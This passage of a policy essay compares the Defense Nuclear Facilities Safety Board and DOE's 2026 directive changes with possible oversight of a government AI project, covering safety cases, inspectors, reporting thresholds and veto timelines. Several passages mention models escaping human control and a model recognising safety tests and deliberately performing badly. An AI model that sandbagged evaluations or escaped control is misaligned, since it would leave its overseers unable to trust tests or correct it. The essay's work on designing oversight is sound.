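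By May 2026 the Department was reviewing about 80 orders, according to a deputy director at Los Alamos who spoke to the county council (Exchange Monitor, *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work*, 2026). In March the Board had written to the Secretary that it could not tell which safety standards to plan to review that year. It asked for a briefing and urged the Department to keep circulating drafts to safety experts, but the Department had already told its field offices not to share draft directives with the Board.

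The Department announced the first results on August 13, under the name Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative. According to a later congressional letter, it had revised 46 directives and canceled four. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) put the total at about 58, including 34 in the lab's own contract. It is unclear why the counts differ.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) said the department was removing outdated and duplicative requirements to give scientists and engineers more time for their work. Officials had consulted laboratory leaders and subject experts, and they promised to maintain rigorous safety standards. They also cited more than 30 years of advice from Congress, GAO, the National Academies and others who had found the directives too complex.

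Pointless paperwork can be a hazard if it distracts people from real dangers. The Department finished this first round of changes within ten months of the memorandum, and a regulator that had to propose each change and answer public comments would probably have taken longer. But the appeal to outside advice is selective. GAO's complaints about complexity do not support letting the Department simplify safety rules without an independent check, because GAO also criticized the Department's self-regulation for decades. The announcement contains no analysis of how the changes would affect safety.

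On November 20 Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the Department, asked its acting inspector general to investigate. Their letter, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published, raises four subjects:

- whether contractors influenced or drafted the changes, and whether workers and independent experts had a say;
- what safety analysis the Department did, and whether saving money was the main motive;
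- whether the changes weaken the Department's ability to oversee its contractors;
- whether officials will still notice accidents, worker exposures and cost overruns early.

Murray and Kaptur fear that the new directives end standardized reporting of accidents and injuries. If they are right, this is the most worrying change, because those reports are the best way to find out whether the other changes have made the plants more dangerous. Fewer reported injuries after August 2026 could mean safer work or just less reporting.

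The letter requests a briefing by December 20 on the review's scope and timing. The inspector general can find out who wrote the changes and why, but the directives are already out and the laboratories are rewriting their procedures to match. The Board could have given its opinion earlier if it had seen the drafts.

The Secretary has also tried to loosen other checks. GAO reported in July 2026 that in March 2025 he ordered fewer independent reviews of construction projects costing $300 million to $1 billion, though the revision of that order was on hold in March 2026.

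### When each option would be best

The present arrangement would be the best choice if Presidents filled the Board's seats, Secretaries responded to it and shared information, and a regulator would prevent few additional accidents. The first two conditions held well enough for much of the Board's history, but neither holds in late 2026.

Regulation would be best only if a regulator could license decades-old weapons plants without long shutdowns and the Department gave up part of its own oversight. Nobody has tested either condition. The NRC could run another simulated review at one weapons facility, such as the Los Alamos plutonium building; the trial in the 1990s needed no new law. A regulator would also need protection from political pressure, since the President appoints the NRC's commissioners too. But license conditions would stay in force even if the commission lost its quorum, while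 the Board loses its main power when its members leave.

Abolition makes sense only if the Department's own inspectors would find the same hazards and get them repaired. An auditor could check this by counting how many of the Board's findings from the past ten years the Department had already recorded and paid to fix. If it had done so for nearly all of them, Sullivan would have been right that the Board duplicated the Department's work.

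A stronger adviser is the best option if the Department is mostly silent or slow and seldom refuses outright. The record fits this description better than the other three. Even a stronger Board would need a President willing to appoint its members, and no remedy available to an adviser can replace those appointments.

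## What the Board's design implies for government-run AI projects

A government that builds advanced AI itself has to choose, as Congress did for the weapons plants in 1988, between an outside body that only advises and one that can stop the work. The US government already runs a large AI program inside the Department of Energy, and several proposals would go much further.

### Existing projects and proposals

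The Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. Its goal is to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). The first projects covered energy, basic science and national security (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). By October 2026, the mission had 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The Department is also joining its supercomputers, experimental facilities, data and production capabilities into one AI-driven system (Department of Energy, *The Genesis Mission Platform*).

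The Genesis Mission only partly resembles the weapons complex, because its plans are to use AI for research, not to secretly build the most capable model possible. The Board has no general authority over the mission, because a supercomputer is not a defense nuclear facility. The Board could probably examine an AI system that affected such a facility, such as one a contractor used to write a plant's safety basis.

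Other proposals are closer to the Manhattan Project. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) covered the security, ownership and chain of command of such a project. By June 2026 President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both open to partial government ownership of AI companies, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) called for the government to take the companies over.

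Adam Thierer opposed government control of any kind in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) rates a fully state-run project as very unlikely because of its cost, the legal obstacles and the government's lack of capacity. It proposes a partnership between companies and allied governments instead. The US government does not appear to have started a Manhattan-style AI project.

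Few writers on AI have considered the Board as a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, describes researchers who look to the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration for ways to regulate AI companies. Others borrow from nuclear liability law or want developers to prove that their risks stay below set limits.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines a US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. She finds the Board "more instructive" than the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the President on nuclear energy and took advice from four physicists who were not full members. Her reason is that the Board's members must be experts and the Senate must confirm them. But she would give an AI board the power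 to forbid work, which Congress denied the Board.

### One body with three jobs

The head of a government AI project would have the same conflict of interest as the Secretary of Energy. One organization would build a model, decide how to use it and judge whether it was safe, while its superiors pressed it to stay ahead of a rival country. Secrecy would also keep out the customers, competitors and journalists who can expose a private company's mistakes.

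Gibbons cites two experts who object that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful general-purpose tool. This is a good objection to comparing warheads with a company's products, but it matters less for a secret project, where the main risks come before any release. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that spies could steal a model, its developers could misuse it, or it could escape human control, possibly before training ends.

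In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The groups wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set binding safety standards. An outsider would then set a company's standards, but a government that owned an AI project would be setting its own.

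Putting the overseer in another department would not solve this. The Commerce Department's center for testing AI is an independent division, but in November 2026 its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The Board is similarly exposed to the President. A President who had staked his reputation on a national AI project would have more reason than usual to want its overseer to stay quiet.

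### Recommendations and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. It is the closest thing in AI to a safety basis, and the people who want to do the work write both. An outside board could review a safety case and recommend, for example, that the project repeat a weak test. The project's head would have to accept or reject the recommendation in writing.

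Hastings-Woodhouse would require a safety case at four points:

- before the main training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data;
- after that run, before further training to shape the model's behavior;
- before the project uses the model internally;
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

An adviser would have the most influence at the first point, because a training run, like a building, is cheapest to change before work starts.

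Publicity is harder to transfer, because the Board relies on a Secretary's reluctance to refuse safety advice in public, and a secret project would be able to publish very little of that advice. The full text could go to members of Congress with clearances, and the public could learn the recommendation's date, its general subject and whether the project had accepted it. The project's own officials should not have the final say over that summary, because they could hide criticism behind a sensitivity review like the one that interrupted the Board's inspection reports in 2026.

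### Inspectors in the data center

Resident inspectors would work in the data center. Hastings-Woodhouse would give her board the same access to data centers, information and staff that contractors on the site have. The Department promised the Board's inspectors similar access in 2022.

Inspectors at a government-run AI project would need access to the training logs, the test results and the record of which systems the model can use, as well as to the building. An inspector at Los Alamos can see smoke coming from a glove box, but a model that behaves strangely may leave evidence only in software. The inspectors would not need permission to copy the model, and withholding that permission would reduce the risk of theft.

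Inspectors also depend on people who are willing to talk to them. The Board's last known investigation began with complaints from workers. For an AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a procedure modeled on one at the NRC. When an employee raises a technical disagreement, three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, examine it. A representative can argue the case so that the employee stays anonymous.

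Existing law protects contractors' employees who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. That could be hard to prove for an AI risk that nobody has seen before. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a proposal that would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up makes a catastrophe less likely.

### Reports on models in internal use

A project could use a model for months without releasing it, for instance to write code or help design the next model. A power like the Board's to demand reports would suit this stage well. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends reports at regular intervals, whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability, and whenever "effective compute" grows by a set factor. Effective compute includes both the computing power behind a model and improvements in method that get more out of the same machines.

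The factor greatly affects how many reports a project would have to submit. In the safety policies she reviewed, OpenAI tested its models at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. A project that increased its effective compute a hundredfold would have to submit six reports under the first rule, three under the second and two under the third.

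Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). An overseer would have to ask a government project for the same information. But the Department's missed reports to the Board show that a duty to report is weak without consequences. An AI law could give the project a reason to report on time by making permission to use a model expire if the report on it was late.

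### Defining what the overseer covers

Congress defined the Board's remit by facility. That works fairly well for plutonium, though it has led to disputes over trucks, suppliers and electrical testers. It would work badly for AI, because a project could move a model from a data center covered by oversight to one that was not covered.

A definition based on computing power can become outdated. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which his successor revoked in January 2025, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. As methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer calculations, so a dangerous model could fall below a fixed threshold. The law would work better if it covered any model above a threshold that the overseer can update, every copy or modified version of that model, and the computers that run them.

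The law would also have to separate safety from strategy. Hastings-Woodhouse would let her board judge whether a model was technically safe but not how the country should use it against an adversary. She concedes the two are hard to separate, because fear of a rival can change how much risk people accept. NNSA and the Board have a similar dispute over weapon safety at Pantex. An AI law should specify who settles such disputes and require the project to share the information in the meantime.

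### Advice or a veto

Hastings-Woodhouse's board would have to approve each training run that crossed a new threshold of computing power, as well as certain uses of a model in research. The riskiest decisions would need a supermajority.

The Department can continue its work when the Board has no quorum. If an AI project could not pass a checkpoint without a board vote, an empty board would stop the project there, and a President who wanted it to continue would have to nominate members. If approval required a supermajority of four votes out of five, two vacancies would block every major step.

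This is a strong argument for a veto, but a veto could also delay a project for reasons unrelated to safety. Nominees to the Board have waited more than a year for the Senate to confirm them, and a project held up that long could lose ground to a foreign rival. A President could also choose compliant members or persuade Congress to repeal the rule.

The fear of delay that persuaded Congress in 1988 also applies to AI projects, although they are easier to stop in one respect. Hastings-Woodhouse describes pausing a training run as technically simple. A nuclear plant remains hazardous after a shutdown because the plutonium and waste are still there.

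A similar board for AI might have more trouble finding qualified members than the Board does. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Familiarity with those ideas strongly predicted how the experts saw the danger. Requiring members to know the subject would therefore also select for a particular view of it, and critics could reasonably call the board one-sided. Many other candidates would come from AI companies and might already be working for the project.

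### No agreed measure of harm

The Department's 25 rem guideline gave the Board a definite figure to cite, and AI has no equivalent. An analyst could in principle estimate expected deaths by multiplying the chance that a model can help with an attack, the chance that somebody tries, the chance that the safeguards fail and the number of people who would die, but there is little data on any of these factors for a new kind of attack. A model may also recognize a test and deliberately perform badly on it, so a reassuring result can be misleading.

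The government's main guidance on AI risk leaves companies to choose their own tolerances. Anthropic suggested a numerical tolerance in a draft bill that leaked in October 2026, but it would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware (*Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that the bill as a whole could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was.

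A threshold of this kind specifies how bad a disaster must be, but not how likely. The nuclear industry also has figures for likelihood. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, reactor designers must show the NRC that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

Agreeing on a numerical standard would not end the arguments, as the disputes over the Los Alamos dose estimates showed. But without any standard, "adequate" would mean whatever the project's managers were willing to accept at the time. Until the science improves, an overseer could use conditions that people can check. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests testing whether a model can do something plainly dangerous, such as guiding an amateur through every step of making and using a biological weapon. If it can, work would stop until the project had effective safeguards.

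### A hazard that can be copied

A piece of plutonium can only be in one place, and its danger usually falls with distance. An AI model is a set of numbers, so a thief can copy it and leave the original untouched. The project might not notice the theft, and it could not get the copy back or undo the theft by repairing the data center.

Late advice can be worth much less to an AI project than to a nuclear facility. The Board spent years pressing for better fire protection at Los Alamos, and each improvement still reduced the danger. But advice to keep a model off the internet is of little use once the model has spread. The overseer's approval therefore matters most before steps that the project cannot reverse, such as connecting a model to outside networks. For steps that the project can undo within minutes, advice may be enough.

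### One recommendation on the Board's clock

Suppose a government project improves its models as fast as Anthropic did in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 and Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 153 days later. On June 9 the project lets its latest model write code for training the next one. The same day, the project's advisory board, which works under the same law as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, finds that the model could probably recognize the safety tests it had passed. The board drafts a recommendation to withdraw the model's access until the project has run better tests.

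The project's head agrees with everything, and nobody asks for extra time.

| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2026 | 0 | The board sends its draft |
| July 9, 2026 | 30 | The project comments, and the board publishes its recommendation |
| August 23, 2026 | 75 | The project's head accepts it |
| November 9, 2026 | 153 | A new model replaces the one that worried the board |
| November 21, 2026 | 165 | The project delivers its plan |
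| November 21, 2027 | 530 | The work is due |

The project delivers its plan 12 days after the model it concerns has been replaced. By then, the old model may have helped to build its successor, and the procedure has not required the project to restrict the old model. At the same pace, two more models would follow before the work was due. If the project took as long as the Department did over Recommendation 2020-1, it would deliver its plan in February 2029, six models later.

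The comparison is rough, since a secret project may produce new models faster or slower than public releases suggest. Some recommendations, such as those about guards, inspectors' access or the treatment of employees who raise concerns, would also still be useful a year later, even if the model had been replaced.

For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a much faster government system that already carries intelligence about imminent threats to the President and other senior officials. In its first year, around 1960, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Someone must still decide how to respond to a warning, so she would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run at once, with senior approval needed to keep it stopped.

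Recommendations could also follow the project's checkpoints instead of the calendar. However quickly the work was moving, the project could not give a model new access until the project's head had answered the board's advice. The board would need a deadline too, perhaps ten days, and Congress would have to decide what happens if the board misses it. If the project could go ahead, vacancies on the board would disable the oversight. If the project had to wait, the board could veto the new access by not responding.

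### Government evaluators inside private companies

The draft SAFE AI Act would give government staff much more power over private companies than the Board has over the Department. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the staff would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improved and require people to keep control of AI research.

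| | The Board | Hastings-Woodhouse's AI board | Draft SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it oversees | The Department of Energy | One government AGI project | Private AI developers |
| What its staff do on site | Watch the work and report on it | Have the same access as contractors | Test the models |
| Who can stop the work | The Department itself | The board | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Main weakness | The Department can ignore it | Vacancies could block the project | The Secretary answers to the President |

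The act's evaluators would avoid two of the Board's difficulties. They would run their own tests, so they would depend less on a developer's account of its model, and they would report to officials who could act on the results. They would also evaluate models in internal use, which a law about public releases would not cover.

Under the act, the Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, slightly longer than the entire 530-day procedure above. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the act's biggest problem.

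Two competing bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organizations to check AI models. The White House's "Super Intelligence Force" wants companies to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). An auditor chosen and paid by a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it that a government evaluator lacks.

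But a government evaluator is independent of the developer only while the developer is private. If the government bought a large share of a company, it would profit from the models that its evaluators might have to block. If it ran the project itself, the Secretary of Commerce would have to stop the work of another department that serves the same President. The act is written for companies, and it is unclear whether it would apply to a federal agency.
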